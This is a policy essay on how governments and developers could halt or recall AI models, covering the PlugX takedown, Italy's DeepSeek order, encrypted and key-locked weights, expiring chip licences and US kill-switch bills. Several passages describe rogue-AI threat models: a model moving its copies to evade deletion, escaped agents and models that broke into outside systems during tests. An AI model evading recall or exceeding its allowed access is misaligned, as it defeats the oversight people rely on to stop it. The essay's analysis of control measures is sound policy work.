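A government can sometimes access hosts' machines itself instead of ordering the hosts to act. The closest precedent is the removal of malicious software with a court's permission. Hackers backed by the Chinese state used a program called PlugX to control thousands of Windows computers, many of them in homes. In August 2024 the Justice Department obtained the first of nine warrants to delete PlugX from computers in the United States. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had removed it from about 4,258 computers and networks.

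The FBI removed PlugX without having to break into each infected computer. According to Courthouse News, in September 2023 the French security company Sekoia discovered the server that the hackers used to send commands to infected computers, and French police had taken control of the infrastructure by July 2024. PlugX already had a command for removing itself. The FBI and the French sent that command, and the program deleted its own files and stopped. The FBI had first tested the command to confirm that it would not damage the computers' other functions or collect their contents. It told the owners afterwards, through their internet providers.

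In September 2024 the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* announced a second operation, in which the FBI disrupted a network of more than 200,000 hacked routers, cameras and other devices in the United States and elsewhere. Hackers working for a company in Beijing ran the network. Agents took over the hackers' control system and used it to send disabling commands. The hackers tried to stop them by flooding the FBI's equipment with traffic, but failed.

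Weights have no equivalent of the control server. A downloaded model does not contact its developer for instructions and contains no command for deleting itself, so taking over one computer would not let the FBI affect the others. The exposed Ollama servers are a partial exception, because anyone who can connect to one can tell it to delete a model. Agents could in theory remove a named model from the servers that Xu and colleagues found. But many of the servers are abroad, a holder can rename the file, and anyone could download the model again.

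The owners' wishes matter as much as the technology. People with PlugX on their computers had not chosen it and had no reason to keep it, but people who download a model do so on purpose. US rules on remote warrants reflect this difference. Since 2016, a judge has been able to authorise remote access to computers outside the court's district if someone has used technology to hide where the computer is, or if hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts. The first condition might cover a thief who uses an anonymising network. Neither would normally cover a hobbyist who lawfully downloaded a model at home, and there would be no crime on which to base the warrant.

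The PlugX precedent applies best to a model that spreads by hacking into other people's computers. The owners would want it removed, and the damage would probably justify a warrant. But the PlugX operation took about 16 months from the discovery of the server to the expiry of the last warrant, even though the program did not act to avoid deletion. A model that detected the first deletions could move its remaining copies or stop using the channel that revealed them.

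The court order in the PlugX case let the Justice Department delay its announcement until January, The Record reports, so the hackers got no public warning while the deletions were under way. Officials removing a model would have the same reason to stay quiet, but computer owners who learned months later that the government had deleted a file they had lawfully downloaded would have good grounds to complain.

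### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Even a government with strong powers over hosts usually has no such powers abroad. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model as a free chatbot and as weights under a permissive licence. Eight days later the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The two companies behind the service replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect.

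DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before. People who had installed it or who used the website could reportedly still reach the service at first. DeepSeek had no office or servers in Italy for the Garante to inspect, so the practical effect depended heavily on two American companies, Apple and Google.

The order did not apply to the published weights. Anyone in Italy could still download R1 from Hugging Face, or one of the smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, some of which fit on a laptop. In the days before the order, Hugging Face's chief executive said users had already made more than 500 modified versions. Microsoft added R1 to its cloud on 29 January and Amazon did so the next day, and the order bound neither company.

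The published weights did not undermine the Garante's aim of keeping personal data from going to China, because someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends no data there. The weights arguably gave Italians a more private way to use the same model. But if the Garante had acted because the model itself was dangerous, the same measures would have removed only the most convenient way to use it.

An earlier Italian case shows how much easier it is to stop a closed model. When the Garante restricted ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, OpenAI blocked users in Italy, then restored access about four weeks later after making changes. Italians could get around the block only by pretending to be abroad, because they had no copy of the weights to run themselves.

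Other European regulators have gone directly to the intermediaries. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, which left the two companies to decide whether to remove it. Italy's Piracy Shield system, designed for illegal football streams, requires internet providers to block a reported address within 30 minutes. In October 2024 it blocked part of Google Drive by mistake, and many Italians could not download their files for hours. A regulator could use a similar system against a foreign website that served a banned model, but this would not affect copies already in the country.

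### Last resorts against copies nobody can find

If officials cannot locate the copies, every remaining option affects many people who have nothing to do with the copies. In November 2025, RAND researcher Michael Vermeer explored three options for fighting a rogue AI spread across the world: high-altitude nuclear explosions, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), he found none reliable and warned of severe collateral damage and possible nuclear retaliation.

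A nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power lines over a huge area. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The pulse knocked out about 300 street lights in Honolulu, about 1,450 kilometres away, and radiation from the test later disabled several satellites.

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion 400 kilometres up can reach the ground as far as the horizon, about 2,200 kilometres away, covering about 15 million square kilometres, or 3 percent of the Earth's surface. Covering all land would take at least ten explosions, and in practice many more, because the circles overlap and the pulse is weaker in some places. Nobody knows how many data centres would fail. Hospitals and water systems are mostly less protected than data centres, and other nuclear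 powers might mistake the launches for an attack. A copy of the model on an unplugged disk would probably survive and could run again once someone found a working computer.

An internet shutdown would kill fewer people directly, but there is no single switch for it. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks that use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If a network withdraws its announcements, other networks can't reach it. Facebook accidentally did this in October 2021 and was offline for about six hours. According to 112.ua, Vermeer considers interfering with this protocol as one method, but the number of cables and the internet's redundancy could make a complete disconnection practically impossible.

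Some governments have shut down the internet in their own countries. In early 2011, Egypt's government cut off almost all internet access for five days by ordering a handful of providers to stop service, which worked because it had power over those companies. The OECD estimated the direct cost at about $90 million. The shutdown would not have stopped a model running on a server in Cairo, though it would have prevented the model from reaching anyone abroad. A worldwide shutdown would require most governments to act together, and officials would lose the communications they needed to coordinate it.

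Cutting power to a wide area has the same drawbacks as disconnecting a single building, but on a much larger scale. On 28 April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity for several hours or longer. Trains stopped, and authorities linked several deaths to the blackout, but data-centre operators reported that they kept running on their generators. A deliberate blackout would therefore harm households well before it affected the data centres likely to host a frontier model.

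Specialised AI tools might hunt for a rogue system or compete with it for computing power. They could work without cutting off anyone's electricity, but they would have to spread through other people's computers, and whoever released them might not be able to recall them either. According to 112.ua, the rogue AI might also turn them to its own use.

Before choosing any of these measures, a government would need to know what it was facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Finding out who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. If the attackers were really a foreign state's hackers, shutting down the internet would punish the wrong people, and exploding a nuclear weapon might start a war.

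## Building an off switch into weights or chips

Halt orders, injunctions and police operations depend on someone finding the machine that runs a copy. Some engineers have proposed building models or chips that run only if the user keeps obtaining new keys or licences. The issuer can then stop a copy by refusing to renew them, even without knowing where the copy is. Subscription software works in a similar way, since it stops on every computer when the subscription ends.

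Requiring permission to run is more dependable than sending a command to switch off. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which describes a design for licence checks inside AI chips, Petrie (2025) points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. He proposes a dead man's switch instead, which stops the chip when its permission lapses.

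Developers can encrypt a model's weights, or alter them, so that they work only with a key. Chip makers can build hardware that needs an unexpired licence to run. Chips can also verify their location, which can give the issuer a reason to refuse a licence but does not itself switch anything off.

### Encrypted weights and approved hardware

Encryption protects weights stored on a disk, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the computer can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system and the administrators.

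The developer also needs proof that a distant machine has this protection. Remote attestation supplies it. When the sealed environment starts, the hardware calculates a short code from the software it has loaded, which would change if anyone altered the software. It then signs the code with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. *Amulet* (2025), a design for protecting models on users' own devices, releases a model in roughly these steps:

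1. The sealed environment on the user's device sends its signed report to the developer's server.
2. The server checks that the hardware and software are ones the developer trusts.
3. If they are, the user downloads the encrypted weights, and the environment obtains a decryption key through the attestation process.
4. The environment decrypts the weights inside its sealed area, where the user cannot read them.

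The developer controls the switch because its server can refuse to release the key. A key already released may keep working, however. To stop copies that are already running, the developer would have to write the approved software to request a new key regularly, such as every day, and shut down if none arrives. The signed report would show whether a customer was running that software or a version without this rule.

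With such a switch, a government could order the developer to stop a model in its customers' private deployments, and the developer could do so remotely. Those copies would no longer be outside the developer's control. Under SB 1047's final wording, a court might well have decided that the developer controlled them.

The developer also depends on the chip maker, whose signature makes the proof credible, and sometimes on a separate company that checks the reports. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks an Intel-based sealed environment together with Nvidia's H100 or B200 chips. If such a service failed, models that nobody meant to recall could stop running.

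*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much this protection slows a model down. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but their method was careful. They ran each task with and without protection on the same server, which had eight B200 chips. A model with 229 billion parameters ran about 1.5 percent slower on four chips and about 3 percent slower on all eight. Training slowed by 10 to 13 percent. The calculations ran as fast as before, and the delay came from encrypting data and commands as they moved to the chips and between them. Training slowed more because its chips exchange so much data.

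Poor settings raised the loss to between 30 and 40 percent, so a customer who turned the protection on without adjusting the settings could see a much larger loss than expected. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a loss of 4 to 7 percent with a much smaller model, Llama 2 7B.

On a server that writes 2,000 tokens per second, a 3 percent loss is 60 tokens per second, enough for three readers at 20 tokens per second each. Most customers could accept that. But on a training run that uses $100 million of computing time, a slowdown of 10 to 13 percent adds more than $10 million to the cost and delays the model, so a developer racing its competitors may choose to train without protection. These figures measure only speed. Asad and Grunseid assumed the system was secure and did not test its security.

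A thief who copies the encrypted file cannot use it, because the developer's server will not release the key to an unapproved machine. A model that tried to copy itself elsewhere would face the same barrier if it had access only to the encrypted file.

### Weights locked to a key or a device

A locked model needs no decryption. Its owner alters the weights so that the model produces nonsense unless a key corrects the calculation while it runs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLA*, do this with a modified AI chip:

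1. The owner finds a group of values inside one layer of the model on which the answers depend heavily.
2. The owner adjusts the weights so that the model works only if something rearranges those values in a secret order partway through the calculation.
3. The secret order is the key, and approved chips store it in tamper-resistant memory.
4. A small extra circuit in each approved chip rearranges the values as the model runs. On any other chip they stay in the wrong order.

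Li and colleagues locked four language models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, and all four became unusable without the right key. A 7,168-bit key added less than 0.1 percent to the computation. The locked file need not be secret, so the owner can send it over a public channel. In simulated attacks on the longest keys, the attacker never returned more than 38 percent of the protected values to their original positions. That is encouraging, but each attempt lasted at most two hours, and they acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power might still restore the model. Their experiments ran on an ordinary workstation, not on a chip with the extra circuit.

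LLA protects against theft better than it supports a recall. Once a chip is approved, it can keep running the owner's present and future models. An owner recalling a model could stop approving new chips, but customers who already have approved chips could continue to run it. To stop them, the owner would need a key that expired, which Li and colleagues do not describe.

Other designs lock a model to a phone or similar device. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of such defences, describes TransLinkGuard, which rearranges the weights and makes authorisation part of the model's calculation, so a copied file would be of little use on another device.

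Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, use part of the model as its key. The owner finds the small set of weights that matter most, sets them to zero in the distributed file, and keeps their true values as the key. Authorised users put the values back. To update the model, the owner changes only these weights, so it can send customers a short new key instead of a new file.

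Wang and colleagues tested small image and language models, none close to a frontier model. Authorised users lost no meaningful accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Without the key, one model sorted images into 100 categories with 1.02 percent accuracy, about the same as guessing. Models locked with earlier methods still worked fairly well without a key after an update.

Locking is weak if the customer can read the key, because they can then restore the complete model and keep it permanently. The owner could withhold only later updates. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that trusted hardware will store and release the key. They see locking as a complement to confidential computing, because the hardware hides the key from the customer and the lock makes a leaked file useless without the key.

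The results above come from the inventors' own tests, and there is little independent evidence that these locks work. Planted fingerprints also looked strong in their inventors' tests but often failed when rival teams tested them. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) warns that current methods for releasing protected weights lack a formal security foundation, which leaves it unclear what kinds of attacker they can resist.

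### Copies that leak in the clear

Encryption and locking protect a model only while attackers cannot obtain its unencrypted weights or, for a locked model, the original file or the key. An unprotected copy that leaks has no off switch, so its holder can run it indefinitely on any suitable hardware, and the developer cannot add the protection afterwards.

Encrypted delivery would probably have prevented the Mistral leak, because the customer's employee could have uploaded only a file that nobody else could open. It would have suited Meta's first LLaMA release less well, because Meta gave researchers the weights to study and modify. They could have done some of that inside a sealed environment, but only with tools Meta had approved.

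Developers' own researchers have the same needs. A company could therefore encrypt every customer's copy but keep unencrypted copies on its research systems, and a capable thief would target those systems. The off switch would then work on honest customers' copies but not on the stolen copy, which would worry the government most.

Developers who release open weights deliberately give up the off switch. A developer could instead publish locked weights and issue keys to anyone who asked, which would let it refuse to issue keys later. But users would lose their independence from the developer, which Hugging Face relied on when it used GLM 5.2 to investigate a break-in to its systems.

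### Chips with licences that expire

A chip can be designed to stop working without a licence, whatever model it is running, so this control also affects weights that leaked unencrypted. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes such a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. After using that amount, the chip shuts down or slows down until its operator gets a new licence. Writers on the subject call this offline licensing because the chip does not need a permanent internet connection.

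In Petrie's design, each chip contains thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a minor but essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of data, and works as follows:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. The chip's owner passes the nonce to the authoriser, the body that issues licences.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with its private key and sends it back.
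4. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the calculation, and the chip's results become useless.

Because a licence is valid for only one nonce, an owner cannot use it twice. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A power cut that outlasted a building's generators would therefore leave every chip inside needing a new licence.

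These figures are estimates, because nobody has measured the overhead on a working chip. Petrie calculates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

The authoriser controls the off switch. Petrie leaves open who that should be, but suggests a national regulator or a group of countries bound by an agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the licences as a pause button that would let governments or an international body halt AI development even after the chips had been sold.

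Several parties can share the power to sign licences, with a set number of signatures required for each one. Suppose five parties hold keys and any three can issue a licence. A thief would have to steal three keys to issue false licences, and three holders would have to refuse before the chips stopped. If all five had to sign, theft would be harder, but any one holder could shut down every chip in the scheme. With *n* holders and *k* required signatures, a halt takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. Countries would want a low *k* if they feared a reckless halt and a high *k* if they feared a reckless renewal.

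Chip licences are of limited use in a recall because they control chips rather than particular models. A stolen chip stops working when its licence expires. But if someone steals a model's weights and runs them on a rented server, the cloud company, which has done nothing wrong, renews its chips' licences as usual and the model keeps running. To stop a copy that nobody could find, the authoriser would have to refuse licences for every chip that might be running it, including those used by hospitals and banks.

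The authoriser could be more selective if it required evidence about the software on each chip before renewing. Attestation might provide some of this evidence, but customers would have to tell an outside body something about which models they run, and an error in the list of approved software could shut them down.

### How quickly refusals take effect

Suppose a company has 3,000 identical chips with 30-day licences, and 100 licences expire each day. If the authoriser begins refusing all renewals, 100 chips stop each day. After *t* days, the share of capacity left is 1 − *t*/30, so half the chips are running after 15 days and none after 30. Over those 30 days, the company can still do 15 days' worth of its normal work.

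Now suppose that a quarter of the chips, 750 of them, predate the scheme and need no licence. Only 75 chips stop each day.

| Days after refusals begin | Chips running if all need licences | Chips running if a quarter predate the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 (100%) | 3,000 (100%) |
| 10 | 2,000 (67%) | 2,250 (75%) |
| 15 | 1,500 (50%) | 1,875 (62.5%) |
| 20 | 1,000 (33%) | 1,500 (50%) |
| 30 | 0 | 750 (25%) |

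Capacity takes 20 days to fall by half instead of 15, and it never falls below a quarter. Older chips are usually slower. If each did a third of the work of a new one, the 750 would provide 10 percent of the fleet's original capacity instead of 25 percent. But they would still fill 93 eight-chip servers, far more than someone seeking help with a weapon would need.

The straight line also depends on a large fleet with staggered expiry dates. On a single server whose eight licences all expire together, a model runs at full speed until they expire, which could be tomorrow or in 30 days, and then stops. Because Petrie's blocks count operations instead of days, an allowance sized for 30 days of constant work would last 60 days on a chip busy half the time.

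Shorter licences would stop the fleet sooner. With three-day terms, half of it would stop in a day and a half. But every owner would then need a reply from the authoriser every three days, even during a network failure. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore communications or carry a licence to the building on a storage device.

### Chips that verify their location

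Location checks are the only one of these designs that chip makers and lawmakers are currently pushing on a large scale, mainly to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. One way to check a location is to measure how long a chip takes to reply to a server in a known place:

1. The server sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs a reply, so the server knows which chip sent it.
3. The server measures the time between sending the message and receiving the reply.
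4. Servers in other places do the same, and the overlap of their results narrows down the chip's position.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal covers at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A slow reply is weaker evidence of distance, because ordinary congestion also causes delays. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, which relays a Reuters report, says that Nvidia's software combines such delays with attestation data to estimate which country a chip is in.

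Location verification for chips is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or Shanghai, but not which building to search.

This design lets a server determine where a chip is, but it gives no one a way to shut the chip down. A thief who runs stolen weights on a server in a permitted location is unaffected. Location data becomes part of an off switch only if an authoriser uses it to decide on licences, for instance by refusing to renew the licence of any chip that appears in the wrong country or stops reporting.

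### Nvidia's objection and the replies to it

Nvidia makes most of the chips these proposals would affect, and in August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, rejected off switches outright in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He called them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. His main argument is that attackers would target the switch, and whoever captured it could turn off computers around the world. Nvidia's chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as AI data centres.

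Reber's example is the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993 that gave officials a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the chip made people trust the technology less.

Petrie's design addresses part of this. Several key-holders would have to cooperate to sign a licence, each batch of chips could have different keys, and the authoriser would keep backups in several places. Someone who stole a key could issue licences but could not order chips to turn off, because the design has no such command. An attacker could still stop chips by preventing the authoriser from issuing licences, though owners would have until their current licences expired to find a solution. Unlike the Clipper Chip, the licence controls whether a chip runs and gives no access to the data on it. Petrie lists preventing secret data leaks among his security goals.

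His reply is less persuasive about the risk from the authoriser itself. Extra key-holders protect against a thief, but not against a government that legitimately holds the switch and could use it in a trade dispute. Limiting the scheme to large data-centre chips would spare scanners and game consoles, but hospitals increasingly depend on services that run in those data centres.

An expiring licence could partly meet Nvidia's objections. In its statement, Nvidia opposes controls that work without users' "knowledge and consent" but accepts optional software that customers control. Buyers would know about the licence before paying, but they could not turn it off, and Reber regards any hardwired control beyond the user's reach as a permanent flaw.

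Foreign buyers may also distrust chips that another country's government can disable. China's internet regulator has already demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied that any backdoor existed. A real switch would presumably cause more trouble than this accusation did.

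Supporters of controls reply that some buyers would get more chips. The 2025 text of the Chip Security Act, published by the House China Select Committee, argues that security mechanisms could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), an earlier proposal for offline licensing, suggests that manufacturers might be able to sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. This is a good answer for buyers who otherwise could not get chips, but those who can get similar chips from a company that adds no switch will probably do so, and the scheme will then not cover them.

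The third common objection is that older chips lack the switch. The 2024 proposal offers a partial solution in firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. It estimates that some existing chips could support licences within about a year if they can verify their firmware, prevent a return to older versions, and store data securely when the power is off. Petrie regards firmware as a quick first step and considers security blocks in new chips much harder to overcome. But chips made before manufacturers adopted the blocks would lack them, and data centres keep chips for years. Until most of the older chips had worn out, a halt would follow the right-hand column of the table.

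### Chip-security law and deployed hardware in late 2026

The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, was close to becoming US law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) records that the committee approved the bill on 26 March. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that it would require only $12 million of spending between 2026 and 2031. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed, agreed to include it in the final version.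 Congress still had to pass the defence act, as it has every year for more than half a century.

The Chip Security Act is about smuggling, and nothing in its main requirement would switch off a chip. The March committee text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year after the act takes effect to require that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has diverted the chip to a forbidden country. Commerce could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections.

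Commerce would also study stronger mechanisms and could require them later. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, calculates that this might take about four years from enactment. The original bill left open the possibility of remote kill switches, according to a 2025 press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. Whether Commerce could require them would depend on the final text. The requirement would apply to chips sent abroad, so it would not affect a copy running in the United States.

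In March 2026 the semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account.

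On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). When Nvidia first described the software's location feature, Wccftech reported that customers could choose whether to install it. The software only reads data about each chip and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. It works with three generations of Nvidia chips, but cryptographic attestation covers only the newest two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

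Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the millions that Nvidia has sold. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will inspect customers' sites but has announced neither penalties for companies that refuse the software nor a start date.

A chip's location does not show who is using it, since a customer in one country can rent chips in another. The Commerce Department therefore introduced rules on remote access, which took effect on 19 November. The rules concern Chinese companies that use large clusters abroad, not a thief who rents one server.

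The hardware for encrypted weights is much further along. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips already support confidential computing, and at the CC Summit in June 2026, Nvidia described extending attestation to whole racks of its Vera Rubin systems, in which dozens of chips have to prove their identity together. Wang and colleagues note that Google runs Gemini models in sealed environments on its own chips for its Private AI Compute service. A developer that wanted to send customers encrypted weights could therefore buy most of what it needed. Locked weights are still at the laboratory stage, and Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch.

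## What to do when some copies cannot be recalled

Encrypted weights and expiring chip licences work only on copies that somebody protected in advance. A government facing a dangerous model today can usually stop the developer and its partners from running it, but other copies may keep running. People disagree about whether this limited power is worth having and how to use it after a copy has escaped.

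### Lieu's case for halt powers

Representative Ted Lieu, the Democratic sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, argues that developers can stop the models that are causing trouble now. In a CNBC interview on 6 August, he said that closed-weight models had already committed "unauthorized hacks of other companies", according to his office's account, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

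Lieu also said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem" because people can change them freely after release. He might add them to an alert system later. The bill's text does not exempt these models, but his statement is evidence of what its sponsors intended. The statement should somewhat reassure developers who worry that the government might fine them over copies they cannot stop.

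Lieu (2026) argues in *AI is already too powerful* that the June suspension of Claude Fable 5 proves officials will act in an emergency whether or not they have a suitable law. Commerce used a trade rule that left it no option between doing nothing and causing a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. Under his bill, officials would "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do".

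Lieu compares his proposal with government recalls of food, toys and cars, and with the iPhone, which its owner can erase remotely after a theft. A stolen iPhone can be erased because Apple built it to accept that command and it eventually connects to Apple's servers. Model weights on a thief's disk don't accept commands or connect to the developer's servers, which limits what the bill can do. His examples therefore support power over suppliers better than power to retrieve copies, and the bill mostly provides the former.

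A more damaging objection is that the cited hacks happened during tests, so the bill's testing exclusion may prevent the government from issuing an order. Developers would still have to maintain a shutdown capability, and they could use it without an order. The power to give orders matters only if a company refuses or delays. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says this happened in June, when the government asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it. Anthropic disputes how serious the flaw was.

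### Objections to halt powers

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who said it was "very unlikely" that the government could immediately use a kill switch law to solve cyber intrusions. The Hugging Face breach supports his doubt about speed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in about five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Until investigators knew whose models were involved, officials would not have known where to send an order. Once OpenAI knew, it had reasons to stop the agents even without an order.

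Thierer also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety, which would create "a sort of false baseline". A duty as narrow as being able to switch off one's own service seems unlikely to have that effect. Legislators may be at greater risk of false confidence, since they might believe a kill-switch law had dealt with dangerous models when it did nothing about copies outside the developer's control.

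His strongest objection is that officials are "far more likely" to abuse the power than to stop an intrusion with it. He also thinks any government power to shut off a communications technology threatens free speech. Congress considered an emergency power over the internet in 2010 and abandoned it, partly for that reason.

The June suspension gives some reason for this worry. Rozenshtein, a law professor, describes the order as "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the restrictions while Anthropic was fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. Officials may have had a real security concern, but they published no test that others could use to check it.

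Abuse of the power is as much a reason to set standards for its use as to oppose it. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. Of the two House bills, the FRONTIER Act is closer to his proposal because it requires a written finding and limits how long an order lasts.

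*The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an op-ed on the security news site CyberScoop, extends Nvidia's objection to off switches in chips, that attackers will try to capture them, to the banks, power grids and water systems that depend on AI. The title of the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a stronger claim. For a hosted model, the added danger is probably small. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in an evening without a legally required switch, so an attacker with the right credentials could presumably have done the same. A faster, centralised procedure would make stolen credentials more valuable, but the procedure could require several people's approval.

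The CyberScoop author also asks why foreign governments would run American agents that Washington can switch off. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, an article for businesses, describes how the June suspension cut off British users without warning and calls heavy reliance on foreign technology increasingly risky. Customers who fear another halt have good reason to want the weights on their own machines, through a private deployment or an open-weight model. Frequent halts could therefore increase the number of copies that later halts would not reach.

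In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains that the software around an agent's model, called a harness, may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model if the first stops responding. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that an agent stops. That standard is too strict, because halting a model stops the dangerous part of an agent's work if the agent depends on an ability that only that model has. But if a dozen models have that ability, the halt may only interrupt the agent for a few seconds.

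### Who decides, what stops and when

Klaassen and Frazier (October 2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who orders a shutdown, what it shuts off, and when it is justified. The two House bills differ on all three points.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, advises officials to identify the source of an incident, the least disruptive way to stop it, who controls that mechanism, and how to check the result. If someone is misusing a commercial service, the company can block the person's internet address or account. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, several companies may have to act together, and broader measures do more collateral damage. The host controls the mechanism for stopping an outside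 copy, so an official acting under either House bill could have a justified order but nobody to send it to.

Governments are still deciding whether they want such powers. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that on 18 September Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, ordered an expert panel to consider a kill switch for advanced AI. Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for one that month. The headline's ending, "created in the US", suggests one objection, that a British switch would not stop systems running in other countries.

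### Deciding before release

The most reliable time to stop a dangerous open-weight model is before the developer publishes it. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy and former White House adviser, argues that the national security implications of publishing frontier weights will soon be "simply too severe" unless there is a major technical advance in safety. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* quotes his posts, written after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. He says he does not like the conclusion and denies that he was speaking for OpenAI.

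One of the two main replies from defenders of open weights is that the argument is convenient for companies that sell closed models. Sacks responded to Ball's prediction that the Trump administration would create legal risk around Chinese open models by accusing the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition". Some of them may want that, but the danger could still be real.

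The more substantial reply is that wide access makes everyone safer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned in the same debate against relying on a single model, which would be "one single point of attack, one single source of failure". He also said free AI would be great for chips, which Nvidia sells. Reason reports that after the breach at Hugging Face, Clem Delangue, who runs the company, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Hugging Face had used an open-weight model to investigate the attack after the safeguards on closed models blocked the work.

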